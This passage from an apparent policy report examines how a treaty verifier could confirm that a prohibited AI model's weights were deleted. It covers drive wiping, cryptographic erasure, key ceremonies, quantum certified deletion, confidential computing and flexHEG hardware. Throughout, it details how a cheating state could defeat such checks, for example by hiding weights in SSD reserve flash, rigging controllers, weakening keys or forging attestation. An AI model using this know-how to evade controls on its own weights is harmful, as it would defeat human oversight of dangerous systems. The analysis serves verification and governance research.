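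Some memory will always be left unwiped, because the erasing program and the accelerators' drivers have to be stored somewhere. Amodo expects this to come to less than 1 GiB, compared with 192 GB on a single accelerator. A GB200 tray contains four accelerators, so the facility in the example would have 2,500 trays, and 1 GiB on each adds up to 2.7 TB. The cheat could hide two copies of the model there, split across the trays. The program and drivers take up some of this space, though a cheat could compress them, as attackers did with the software on sensors. The unwiped part would have to be smaller than 200 MB per tray to leave no room for even the 4-bit version. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

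Cutting the power is a simpler way to clear these leftovers. Ordinary memory and accelerator memory normally lose their contents within seconds or minutes of losing power, so switching off the whole site in front of inspectors erases nearly all of this data. Chip makers also have routines for scrubbing accelerator memory, but the verifier would have to trust the chip's own software. But anyone who wanted to keep the weights would put them on a drive, which keeps data without power.

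### Erasing drives

Filling the drives takes much longer than filling the memory. Amodo tested a 1 TB solid-state drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second. After about 12 GiB the speed dropped sharply, because the drive had used up the small fast area where it first puts new data. Filling the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, at an average of 160 MiB per second. Amodo estimates that filling the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours, though writing to several drives in parallel may shorten this.

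A day's interruption is affordable for a one-time check. If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, leaving 10,000 of them idle for 24 hours costs $720,000. The slow drives also weaken the case for generating the random data from a seed. Amodo decided against sending the data over the network because delivering the 500 TB needed for a rack would take two to three hours. If the drives need a day to write the data anyway, the network is not the bottleneck, and the verifier can send the full data over the network, which gives a stronger proof.

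Including the drives also increases the amount of storage where a model could be hidden. With 15 TB in each of 2,500 trays, the facility has 37,500 TB of storage on top of the accelerators' 1,920 TB. The hidden model takes up 0.0025% of the total, and the verifier needs about 272,000 challenges for the same 99.9% chance of detection. At a millisecond each, these still take only a few minutes.

The main problem is that a solid-state drive has more capacity than it makes available to the computer. Flash memory wears out with use, and the drive can't overwrite a cell without first erasing a whole group of cells. A controller inside the drive therefore writes each new version of a block to a fresh place, keeps its own map of where everything is, and holds some capacity in reserve. Returna's *IEEE 2883 vs NIST 800-88*, a vendor's guide, explains that the computer can't reach this reserve, so overwriting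 the drive may leave old data in it. If the reserve is a typical 7% of capacity, the drives in one tray have about 1 TB of it. Every tray could therefore pass a perfect fill-and-challenge test while its drives still held a whole copy of the model. Cankaya lists this leftover flash capacity among the open questions.

Spinning hard disks are much less of a problem, because each block has a fixed place and overwriting it once replaces the data. The main exceptions are damaged areas that the disk has taken out of use.

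Drives also have built-in commands that tell the controller to erase everything, including the reserve, but a controller may carry them out badly. In 2011 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, ran such commands on a number of solid-state drives and then read the flash chips directly. One drive had reported success with all its data intact. They also found that overwriting the whole visible capacity twice usually, but not always, removed everything. These were ordinary faults in commercial products, but a state that wanted to keep a model could write controller software to report success whether or not the data had been erased.

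Official standards are of limited help here because they are meant for owners who want their data gone. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the current guideline from the US standards agency NIST, defines sanitisation as making access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort". It drops the 2014 edition's descriptions of individual techniques, refers organisations to the latest technical standards instead, and puts more weight on validating the result. Blancco, which sells erasure software, likewise warns its customers that a command finishing without an error message does not prove that the data has gone. This advice helps an organisation catch mistakes by its own equipment, but a treaty verifier also has to consider that the owner may have deliberately set up the equipment to report a false result.

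Inspectors can watch a drive go into a shredder, so they don't have to trust its controller to erase the data. But according to Blancco, the technical standard IEEE 2883 withdrew its approval of shredding and pulverising in 2022, because methods of reconstructing data from the pieces had improved. Blancco's products compete with shredders, but the concern is reasonable because current flash chips store very roughly 2 GB per square millimetre, so a fragment 2 mm across could hold 8 GB.

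This matters less for a model than for a bank's customer records, because a few recovered fragments may be enough to expose some customers, whereas a model with most of its weights missing is useless. The owner would have to recover at least 125 such fragments, all readable, to reassemble the example model. Inspectors can prevent that by keeping the debris or having it melted. Drives are also a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, so a prover could afford to lose them and keep its accelerators.

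Inspectors need to know that the right drives went into the shredder. An operator could destroy blank drives and keep the originals, so inspectors have to match serial numbers against an inventory made before the operator knew which drives would be destroyed. They also have to look for storage in unexpected places, such as the flash chips that hold the built-in software of servers, switches and accelerators. These chips are tiny, but a large facility has many thousands of them.

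### What a perfect result shows

Suppose the inspectors know the true capacity of every machine, nothing communicates with the outside, every challenge gets the right answer, and the old drives have been melted down. The verifier then knows that these devices did not contain the weights at the time of the test, but an employee could copy them back from a portable drive an hour later.

The prover also has a legitimate reason to take data out of the building before the test. A total wipe of a working data centre would destroy customer records, permitted models and software, so the owner backs them up first. Inspectors can't tell whether an encrypted backup of many terabytes contains the prohibited model, but an unencrypted one would reveal the owner's secrets to them.

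The effect on a suspicious verifier is small. Take the verifier from the earlier example, who thinks deceit four times as likely as honesty, and say it believes that one cheat in ten would be careless enough to leave the only hidden copy on a declared machine. An honest prover passes the test. A careful cheat passes too, and a careless one does so once in a thousand times. The overall chance that a cheat passes is

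0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.9001

The odds of honesty improve by a factor of 1 / 0.9001, or 1.11, from 1:4 to about 1:3.6. More challenges would hardly change this, because the careful cheat's copy is on a device that nobody tested.

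## Destroying the encryption key instead of the weights

A wipe affects only the devices that inspectors know about. If the prover has only ever stored the weights in encrypted form, it can also disable undiscovered copies by destroying the 256-bit key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. This is called cryptographic erasure.

The method suits a file with many backups. A developer protecting an expensive model keeps copies in several buildings and with cloud companies, and may lose track of some. NIST notes in the July 2025 draft of its guideline on wiping media that cryptographic erasure may be the only workable method for cloud storage, because the owner of the data can't access the physical drives. Cryptographic erasure typically takes a fraction of a second, while overwriting the drives in the earlier example takes more than a day. It also works on the hidden reserve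 of a solid-state drive, provided that everything written there was encrypted. A spy who stole an encrypted copy but not the key can't read it.

An operator can also encrypt each model with its own key and destroy only the key for the model being deleted. It then doesn't need to back up customer records and permitted models first, so it can't use backups as an excuse to take encrypted drives out of the building.

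*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes an efficient way to destroy one key while keeping the others, designed for the notes that AI assistants keep about their users. The owner starts with one secret seed. Hashing it gives two new seeds, hashing those gives four, and after 32 levels there are about four billion, each of which can serve as a key. To destroy one key, the owner deletes the original seed and keeps only the seeds that branch off the path to that key. The owner can use these seeds, of which there are at most 32, to recompute every key except the destroyed one.

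The key of each derived note also depends on the keys of the notes it came from. In one test, an attacker with all the files and the current keys recovered 67 of 71 "forgotten" secrets when every note had an independent key, because the assistant had copied the secrets into other notes. With linked keys, the attacker recovered none. A developer could similarly link the keys of a final model and its rounded versions to the key of the base model, so that deleting the base model's key would make them all unreadable. Permitted models built on the same base would become unreadable too.

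Ameur and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the keys only after the deletion, and acknowledge that no such scheme can delete anything copied out of the system beforehand. A prover under a treaty, however, has had access to the keys and the files all along.

### Testing the conditions

NIST tells owners not to rely on cryptographic erasure if they switched on encryption after storing sensitive data, or don't know whether they did. After a covert run, the verifier can't know whether the weights were stored before encryption was switched on. Even in a monitored run, the training software saves checkpoints throughout, and a single checkpoint on an unencrypted disk defeats the method. The verifier would need trusted software on every machine that could save a checkpoint, from the first day of training.

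The owner must also destroy every copy of the key. The usual safeguard is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that generates keys internally, uses them on request and is designed to erase them if somebody opens the case. Its settings can block the export of keys. But most modules are too slow to decrypt a terabyte of weights, so they usually hold a master key and use it to encrypt a second key, the data key. When a server needs the weights, the module decrypts the data key and passes it to the server, which decrypts the file. An administrator can then copy the data key from the server's memory, and that copy will still decrypt the weights after the owner destroys the master key.

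Operators also back up master keys, because otherwise one broken module could leave them unable to decrypt any of their models. NIST warns against trusting cryptographic erasure for devices with backups or escrowed keys unless the organisation is highly confident about where and how the keys were kept outside the device. A company can reasonably be expected to have that confidence about its own keys, but a verifier would need it about a rival's keys.

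The last condition is that the encryption is sound. According to NIST, the weaker of the key and the encryption method determines how much effort it takes to read the data without the key. If a faulty generator of 256-bit keys can produce only 2⁴⁰ different ones, an attacker making a billion guesses per second can try them all in about 18 minutes.

A prover could introduce such a weakness deliberately. It could compute the key from a secret number stored elsewhere, and the key would still look random. It could also encrypt the key under a second key, unknown to the inspectors, and hide the result in the encrypted file. Nobody would notice an extra 32 bytes among 10¹² bytes of apparent noise. To prevent this, the verifier would have to control both key generation and the software that encrypts the weights.

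### Failures of self-encrypting drives

Self-encrypting drives are the most common use of the method. The drive's controller generates a key, encrypts everything it writes, and replaces the key when the owner gives an erase command. Researchers have repeatedly found serious faults in these drives. *got HW crypto?* (Alendal, Kison and modg, 2015) reports weak keys and backdoors in some of Western Digital's My Passport drives.

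In *Self-encrypting deception* (2019), Meijer and van Gastel examined the controller software of nine models of self-encrypting drives from three manufacturers. They classed five as compromised, meaning that an attacker could read the data without the password, and a sixth as probably compromised. On one, the Crucial MX300, the controller kept spare copies of a key that unlocked all the drive's other keys, and protected those copies only with a blank password.

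A blank password is useless once the key is really gone, but Meijer and van Gastel also found a flaw more relevant to deletion. On the Samsung 840 EVO, released in 2013, the controller sometimes wrote a new key record to a different location, as flash drives do with other data. In about one update in 20, the old record stayed behind, typically for around a week of office use. They recovered an old record and used it to get into a locked drive. After an erase command, a leftover record could bring the "destroyed" key back. Samsung told them that it had stopped moving the key records from the next model onwards.

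Brož, Čierniková and colleagues (2026), in *Linux disk encryption and self-encrypting drives*, tested 38 drives from the outside. They filled an area with a fixed pattern, told the drive to change its key, and read the area back. With sound encryption the result should look random, but on five drives it contained repeated blocks. These drives had reused a value that should differ between sectors, so identical sectors produced identical encrypted data. Brož and colleagues consider this flaw very hard to exploit. It would reveal even less about model weights, which would rarely contain two identical stretches of 512 bytes. Newer drives return only zeros after a key change, so an outsider can't run this test on them.

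Seven of the 38 drives also failed a test of their random numbers. The test was strict enough to fail about one sound drive in ten by chance, but at least six of the seven had gross faults. Two of them kept returning the values 0 to 32 in sequence. The standard doesn't specify whether drives make their encryption keys with the same random number generator, and the key never leaves the drive, so the owner can't check.

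Certification would catch some of these faults. Seagate said its drives had certified protections against the flaws reported in 2019, in a reply published by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws. NIST requires US federal agencies to use encryption modules that have passed an official validation programme. But a government could have its own manufacturer build in a second copy of the key, and an evaluator looking for the manufacturer's mistakes may not find it. Brož and colleagues do not test for such sabotage and say that users have to trust the drive's maker and its software.

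### A key is easier to hide than a model

A party that secretly keeps the key has only 32 bytes to hide. It can convert them into 24 ordinary words, as owners of cryptocurrency do, and have somebody memorise them. Wiping computers can't rule out a hidden copy. A proof of secure erasure also leaves part of a server unwiped. Amodo put that part at under 1 GiB, but 1 GiB has room for 33 million keys.

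If the prover generated the key alone, a suspicious verifier learns almost nothing from watching a module erase it, because the prover could have kept a copy. The verifier needs evidence from the time of the key's creation that nobody could have copied it.

Some organisations already create important keys in front of witnesses, in what they call a key ceremony. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, does this for the key that secures the top level of the domain name system. Its staff follow a written script, with outside witnesses from several countries, and publish video of the proceedings. These witnesses all want the key to be safe, and they trust the maker of the module. A ceremony between rivals would need more precautions, perhaps along these lines:

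1. The parties buy 20 identical modules from a maker that neither of them controls. The inspectors pick two at random, one as a backup, and have specialists take the other 18 apart. If the prover has rigged one module, the chance that it is among the two is one in ten.
2. They set up the two modules in a shielded room without phones or network connections, and search everybody who leaves.
3. The prover enters a secret random number a into both modules, and the verifier enters another, b, from its own sealed device. Each module computes key = hash(a, b). The prover can't work out the key without b, even if it has kept a. The verifier then destroys its record of b, in case the prover's spies find it.
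4. Each module signs a statement that its settings forbid export, and encrypts an agreed test phrase. The encrypted phrase identifies the key without revealing it, and the inspectors keep a copy.
5. The inspectors seal both modules and keep them under watch. When the time comes to destroy the key, each module encrypts the test phrase again, to show that it still holds the same key. It then erases the key, and the inspectors melt both modules down.

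The last step, melting the module, matters because a module's report of success doesn't prove that the key is gone. NIST's sample statement for manufacturers describes a drive that finds a defect where the key is stored, tries to rewrite that spot, and reports success if the rest of the operation went well.

The weakest step is probably the inspection of the dismantled modules, because a few extra circuits on a chip are very hard to find. Using the key is also risky. If a module passes it to an ordinary server, the prover can copy it there, and destroying the module's key would then leave the weights recoverable. To prevent this, the module would have to decrypt the weights itself, even if that is slow, or release the key only to machines that the verifier trusts.

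The parties would have to hold a ceremony before every large training run, permitted or not, but that would be a small burden compared with the slowdown from making training exactly repeatable. Splitting a key between states, so that none can use it alone, is a form of escrow and raises other questions.

### Running the model exposes the weights

Even with a perfect ceremony, the prover has to decrypt the weights to use them. A chip multiplies the actual numbers, so while the example model is answering questions, at least six accelerators hold a complete unencrypted copy. During training, the weights are in the accelerators' memory for months. Whoever controls those machines can copy the model without the key. The verifier would have to rule out such copying at any time between the end of training and the destruction of the key.

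Disk encryption has the same weakness. Meijer and van Gastel point out that encryption software typically keeps its key in memory while the computer is running, and that a self-encrypting drive only moves the key into the drive controller's memory, which is often easy to read too. Brož and colleagues add that operating systems, including Linux, keep the drive's password in memory so that the computer can wake from sleep.

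Destroying the key in a ceremony has little benefit if the prover controlled the machines during training. A prover that cheats carefully will already have an unencrypted copy of the weights, which it can still use after the key is gone. To prevent such copying, the verifier needs chips that keep the weights from the machine's owner even while the model is running.

### Quantum proof of deletion

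Nobody can prove from an ordinary encrypted file that no other copy exists. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare encryption to locking a document in a safe. Someone who has held the safe but never had the key can prove they have given up the document by returning the safe. Returning an encrypted file doesn't prove this, because the holder may have kept a copy that can be decrypted once the key is revealed.

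Storing an encryption key in quantum states can make it harder to copy. A single particle, such as a photon, can carry a bit in either of two ways, called bases. Measuring the particle in the right basis gives the bit, while measuring it in the wrong one gives a random answer and destroys the bit. In general, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so the holder can't copy the particle and try both bases.

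In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the sender prepares a long row of particles and chooses a random bit and a random basis for each. The bits in basis A, called r here, hide the message, and the bits in basis B serve as checks. The sender also transmits an ordinary string of bits:

x = message ⊕ H(r) ⊕ u

The symbol ⊕ means adding bit by bit without carrying, H is a hash function and u is a random string that belongs to the key. A holder who receives the key learns which particles are in basis A, measures them and recovers the message. To delete the message instead, the holder measures every particle in basis B and sends back the results, which form the certificate of deletion. The sender compares these results with the check bits. If they match, the measurements have almost certainly destroyed r, and the message stays hidden even if the key later becomes public.

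A cheat can't spare the particles that matter, because it doesn't know which they are. Suppose it measures k particles in basis A to save their bits and guesses what to report for them. Half of these particles, on average, carry check bits, and it guesses half of those correctly. Its chance of escaping notice is ¾ per particle, or

(¾)ᵏ

For 50 particles, the chance is about one in 1.8 million, ignoring the sender's allowance for noise. Hashing r makes a few saved bits useless, because the cheat needs nearly all of r to compute H(r).

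Broadbent and Islam's proof also covers cleverer attacks. It rests on an uncertainty relation, which for n particles is, apart from a small allowance for failure,

H_min(X | E) + H_max(Z | Z′) ≥ n

X is the string of bits that the sender would get by measuring all n particles in basis A, and Z is the string from basis B. The first term measures how hard X is to guess from whatever the cheat has kept (E). The second is the number of bits the cheat would still need to turn its own result, Z′, into Z. If the certificate is almost perfect, the second term is close to zero, so the first must be close to n and the cheat knows almost nothing about X.

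Other cryptographers have extended the idea. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) traces it back to work by Unruh, in which the holder returned the quantum data instead of sending an ordinary certificate. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) addresses public-key encryption and senders without quantum equipment. In the original scheme, only somebody with a secret key can check the certificate, which would matter in a treaty with many members, and the 2021 paper addresses this problem too. Bartusek and Khurana designed versions in which even unlimited computing power can't recover the message after a valid deletion. Ordinary cryptographic erasure can't offer that, because the encrypted copies survive and somebody may one day break the cipher.

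The equipment is simple in that the honest parties only need to prepare and measure single particles. But the message has to be hidden bit by bit, so the example model would take more than eight trillion particles, which the holder would have to store undisturbed until deletion. Nobody can yet do that. Encoding only a 256-bit key would take far fewer particles, but the security of the weights would then depend on ordinary encryption again.

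Better equipment would not make the method work for a prohibited model. The proof requires that the holder has never had the key and the encoded data at the same time. Broadbent and Islam note that a holder with both could read the message without disturbing the particles and then produce a valid certificate. This condition might suit an outside company that stores a backup and later has to show the owner that it has deleted it. But a state that trained the model already had the weights as an ordinary file. It could put a copy into quantum form, delete that copy with a valid certificate, and keep the original file.

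## Binding weights to particular hardware

If a state has ever held its model as an unencrypted file, destroying a key later proves very little. Hardware binding is meant to prevent unencrypted weights from existing outside the chips that run the model. The operator stores the weights only in encrypted form, and the key goes only to particular processors, which decrypt the weights internally and keep them inaccessible to everyone, including the machine's owner. If this works, a hidden copy is useless without one of those processors. The verifier can then track the processors, which are expensive and much easier to count than files.

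### A protected area inside the processor

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read everything in memory. A trusted execution environment is an area of the processor and its memory that even the operating system can't read. The processor typically encrypts this memory with a key that no software can see, and switches off debugging tools that can look inside a running program. Cloud companies sell this as "confidential computing" to customers who don't want the company to see their data.

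Encryption alone wouldn't protect a model, because the software inside the protected area could copy the weights to a disk. The model's owner uses attestation to find out which software is running there. As the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of each piece of software and signs the hashes with a key unique to the chip and certified by the manufacturer. The owner checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software it has already inspected.

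An accurate attestation can still mislead. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that settings left out of the hashes can change what the software does, and that somebody who exploits a flaw in the operating system can alter a program after it has started. Each attestation also covers only one protected area, so the same machine could run a different model in a second one without changing the attestation for the first.

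### From encrypted file to running model

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a design for running a model on someone else's computers without giving their owner the weights. The accelerator most often discussed for this purpose is Nvidia's H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out how its protection functions, partly from patents and partly by intercepting the traffic between the chip and its software (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026).

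1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary storage. A key service, which is a separate and closely guarded system, holds the key and a list of the software that may receive it.
2. The server starts a trusted execution environment on its main processor, because Nvidia's protection doesn't work without one. The accelerator starts its internal control processors, checking Nvidia's signature on their firmware before running it. It then blocks the rest of the server from its protected memory and most of its control settings.
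3. The accelerator derives a signing key from a secret that Nvidia fused into the chip and from hashes of its firmware. It uses this key to sign a report with 64 measurements. Software in the main processor's protected area checks the signature, asks an Nvidia service whether the chip's certificates are still valid, and compares the measurements with reference values, which also come from Nvidia.
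4. The protected area sends its own signed report to the key service, together with a temporary public key. If the report matches approved software, the service encrypts the weights key so that only this protected area can read it, and sends it back.
5. The protected area decrypts the weights and encrypts them again with a key it shares with the accelerator. The accelerator fetches them through ordinary memory and decrypts them into its own protected memory.
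6. The accelerator calculates with the unencrypted weights, which are now in memory that the server's owner is not supposed to be able to reach.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's control registers, which hold its settings and status information. With the protection on, 99.78% of them returned zero, but 1,042 still returned a value, and Nvidia has not published what each register does. Gu and colleagues also list the security of step 5, the transfer of the weights, as unknown. Nvidia's closed CUDA software handles that step, and they could see which encryption keys the software obtained but not exactly how it used them.

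The test covered a single accelerator with 80 GB of memory, which could hold 8% of the one-terabyte example model. Nvidia has since extended the protection to groups of accelerators, but the test server didn't have that feature. A model that needs six or more accelerators would depend on that feature.

### Clearing the accelerator's memory

When a model shuts down with the protection on, Nvidia's driver divides the accelerator memory that the model occupied into chunks and commands a security processor on the accelerator to fill each chunk with zeros. The processor sets a flag in ordinary memory to report that it has finished.

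Gu and colleagues found that the driver signs these commands, so the server's owner can't alter them unnoticed. But the driver doesn't encrypt them, so the owner can watch the wiping happen. The completion flags are also unprotected, so an owner could in principle change them to make memory appear wiped before it was. Gu and colleagues don't report recovering any data this way. They passed their findings on to Nvidia.

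A treaty verifier shouldn't treat a completion flag as proof of erasure. Resetting the accelerator would be better evidence. According to Nvidia's patents, a reset can delete the shared keys and wipe the memory before the rest of the server can read it, but this again depends on a closed design. Filling the memory with the verifier's own data, or cutting the power, doesn't depend on Nvidia's security software. However, wiping the accelerator clears only a working copy, and the operator can load the model again in minutes as long as the encrypted file exists and the key service will release the key.

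### Removal by withdrawing permission

With hardware-bound weights, the prover doesn't have to find and delete every copy of the file. The model is out of use when no processor can obtain the key. The key service can stop releasing the key by removing the model's software from its list, but machines already running the model have the key and can continue until somebody shuts them down and clears their memory.

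Permission is easy to restore after it has been withdrawn. A prover that runs the key service could withdraw it while the inspectors watch and restore it when they have left. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone allowed to edit the key service's list of approved programs can in effect decrypt the weights, by adding software that copies them out. The list also needs constant upkeep. If researchers find a flaw in an approved program, the key service has to stop releasing keys to that version. Otherwise, an operator could deliberately run it and use the flaw to extract the weights.

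The alternative is to generate the key inside the protected area and never let it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend this for models that need protection from the most capable states. If the key exists only inside certain chips, the verifier can make every encrypted copy unreadable by having those chips destroyed, as with the sealed key modules described earlier. Accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so destroying all 10,000 in the example facility would cost hundreds of millions. Keeping the keys in a few separate, replaceable security chips would be much cheaper, but then the verifier has to be sure that no key has ever passed from them to another chip.

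### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Commercial confidential computing keeps a cloud company from reading its customers' models, but a treaty needs hardware that several governments trust even when one of them owns the machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes such hardware, called flexHEG.

A flexHEG device adds a guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect all the data and instructions that pass between them. The enclosure surrounds the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, it wipes the secret keys inside and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

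The guarantee processor can enforce rules, including the proposal's rule that weights may leave a device only in encrypted form and that only specified other flexHEG devices may decrypt them. A model trained on such devices from the start would never exist as an ordinary file. Developers could still deploy it widely, even in countries they don't trust, because nobody there could extract it or remove its safeguards.

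The chip's owner could set the rules alone, or the devices could accept only rules signed by an agreed group of states. The group could then ban a model that has already been trained by changing the rules so that no device will run it. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring each guarantee processor to install an update at fixed intervals, for example every three months, and to block its chip if the update doesn't arrive. An operator that disconnected its data centre to avoid the new rule could therefore keep using the banned model for up to three months. A shorter interval would reduce this delay but make the chips more likely to stop because of an ordinary network fault or a diplomatic dispute.

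The guarantee processor does not yet exist as a product. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. They also acknowledge that a state able to make chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing accelerators without the extra hardware. Those accelerators could run any unencrypted copy of the weights that had leaked, though not the encrypted weights.

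### Models built into chips or split between participants

Manufacturers can also build a model's weights into the circuits of a chip. In February 2026 the Canadian start-up Taalas announced a chip that contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The example model is 125 times larger. Gloria Z doubts that such chips will meet the needs of frontier developers, who replace their models often and would need a new manufacturing process for each one. Removing such a model would mean collecting and crushing the chips. But the designers need the weights as a file before they can build the chip, so the verifier would still have to account for that file.

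Another approach splits a model among many participants who train and run it together over the internet, so that no participant holds all the weights. The technology is at an early stage. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, but in some of these projects every site had a full copy. Pluralis, a company that aims to keep the pieces apart, proposes to change their internal form continually, so that pieces collected at different times don't fit together. This might stop a few dishonest participants from assembling the full model, but it wouldn't stop a state that trained the model on its own machines, because that state has all the pieces.

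### A prover that owns the building and the chips

In the commercial case, the model's owner and the cloud company are different parties that don't trust each other. Under a treaty, one government may control both, and perhaps the chip manufacturer as well.

A prover that owns the building has unlimited time alone with the hardware. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's protection is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which are difficult and likely to ruin the chip. A state, however, can afford to ruin many chips. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that defeated the protections of current commercial hardware.

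A prover that designed the chip could have built in a hidden way to read the protected memory, but it may not need one. According to Gloria Z, whoever controls a manufacturer's certification keys can in principle produce valid attestation reports for any software without the chip. With a forged report, the prover could get the key to the weights on an ordinary computer. The prover could avoid suspicion by using a rival's chips, but would then have to worry about hidden functions itself. Ansari considers supply-chain tampering a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because a backdoor added during design or manufacture would be in every chip of a production run.

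The most basic problem is that developers normally bind a model to hardware after training it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the unencrypted weights are by then already in the developer's storage, and they describe two remedies. The developer can secure its training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as it has encrypted them, or it can train the model inside a trusted execution environment. Destroying the unencrypted weights protects a company from thieves, but a treaty verifier would have only the prover's promise that no copy remains. Only training inside a trusted execution environment helps the verifier, and the prover would have to start it before anyone knew that the model would be prohibited. If a model was trained covertly on ordinary accelerators, binding its weights afterwards provides almost no evidence that no unencrypted copy remains.

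Binding is much more useful for a monitored run that used protected hardware from the first day, because it can stop a deceitful prover from extracting the weights even if nobody detects the attempt. Suppose the verifier in the earlier example, which thinks deceit is four times as likely as honesty, also believes that half of all extraction attempts would fail. The probability of a hidden copy is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the odds that there is none are 3:2. The wiping test raised those odds only from 1:4 to about 1:3.6. The 50% failure rate is an assumption, however, which the verifier has to base on what it knows about the hardware.

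Petrie and colleagues want to make that knowledge more reliable by publishing the complete design of the guarantee processor. They suggest starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs for security hardware. Experts from each side would question every design choice, take sample chips apart to check that they match the published design, and supervise the factories. Gloria Z also favours open designs and thinks most of the known flaws can be fixed, but she sees no settled solution to manufacturers' control over chip keys. One possibility is to derive each chip's identity from tiny random variations in its manufacture, so that nobody has to generate and install a key.

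The designers also reply that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable. Ansari argues for tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections, so that a state that attacks its own equipment leaves traces for inspectors to find. This is a good answer when cheating takes many chips. To hide a large training run, a state would have to defeat the protection on thousands of chips, which is impractical if each one takes a laboratory days.

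Stealing the weights takes far fewer. In the example, the prover would need to break into six accelerators out of 10,000, or only one if the keys from a single chip were enough to obtain the key to the whole file. Suppose inspectors take apart n accelerators chosen at random. Their chance of finding at least one of six damaged ones is about

1 − (1 − n/10,000)⁶

Taking apart 500 accelerators would give inspectors a 26% chance of finding the damage, and a 90% chance would require taking apart about 3,200. By the time they find it, the prover already has the weights.

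Hardware-bound weights therefore need an enclosure that destroys the keys before an intruder can reach them. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) similarly consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking claims about how chips have been used, but want an automatic response to tampering where a state makes commitments about future use. An enclosure that responds automatically is harder to build than one that only shows evidence of tampering, and a false alarm could disable a working accelerator.

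### Time to treaty-grade hardware

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add the guarantee hardware to all leading accelerator designs. They then allow 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier development, based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. If they had started in April 2025, when the estimate was published, the transition would finish between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for the second half of the decade.

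Ansari cites a similar estimate by Aarne and others for on-chip mechanisms: 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. Both estimates concern the time until most computing power used for frontier AI is under control. That is a reasonable measure for limits on training, but a smuggled model could run on half a dozen old accelerators long after new ones had replaced most of the rest.

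Options that can be deployed sooner are somewhat less secure. Petrie and Aarne discuss changing the firmware of chips already in use and retrofitting existing servers, for instance by replacing the network card with one that acts as a guarantee processor. Firmware is quicker to deploy than new hardware, but it relies on the chips' existing physical protection, which is limited. Petrie and colleagues expect early systems to depend heavily on locks, seals and cameras, with inspections, whistleblowers and spying as further safeguards.

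Ansari compared 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Inspections, export controls and the monitoring of power use are available now. FlexHEG and treaty-grade attestation are rated as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Joint control by several states, which would let them ban a model together, is in the lowest category, "speculative". The ratings come from a review of published work, and at least one of the reasons given for them, that Nvidia's protection works on only one accelerator at a time, is probably out of date. Newer hardware removes that limit, but the protection is still unfit for use against a state that owns the machines.

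The delay also matters because governments can require special hardware in every advanced chip only while a few companies make all of those chips. Ansari warns that this concentration could weaken in about the time it would take to develop and deploy the hardware, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry.

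## Holding weights in escrow or international custody

Hardware that rival governments all trust is years away. Until then, a treaty could require a state to put a prohibited model, or the key to it, in escrow with another party, which would store it on agreed terms. The published treaty drafts contain almost nothing about such arrangements.

### What the treaty drafts require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a fifteen-article agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Article IV bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs of more than 10²². During a monitored run,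 the state must give the coalition's technical body any checkpoint it requests, including the final model. A party that discovers a run above the limit must report it and halt it "if it is ongoing". The article contains no instruction for the weights of a run that has finished, or for the checkpoints of one that stops before completion.

Article V deals much more thoroughly with chips. States may destroy chips only under supervision, and a broken chip counts as a working one until its destruction is certified. None of the ten remaining articles creates a similar duty for weights. Articles VI to X cover chip production, chip use, research and intelligence gathering. Article XI lets the governing council demand AI hardware from a state that breaks the rules.

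Articles XII and XV come closer, because they mention the surrender, removal or destruction of "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). A lawyer could argue that these assets include prohibited models, but the example given is chipmaking equipment. Article XV also requires a state that leaves the agreement to help certify that it can no longer deploy systems above the limits. That ought to cover models the state already has, but the only method listed is removing or disabling its hardware.

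The gap follows from the strategy of Scher and colleagues, who want to halt training before a dangerous model exists. They acknowledge that if one already existed, a treaty would also have to control the running of models, with more invasive checks. They count between 50 and 100 models above the training limit in mid-2025, and accept that nobody can stop people from using the ones whose weights are public. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft concentrates on hardware because software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

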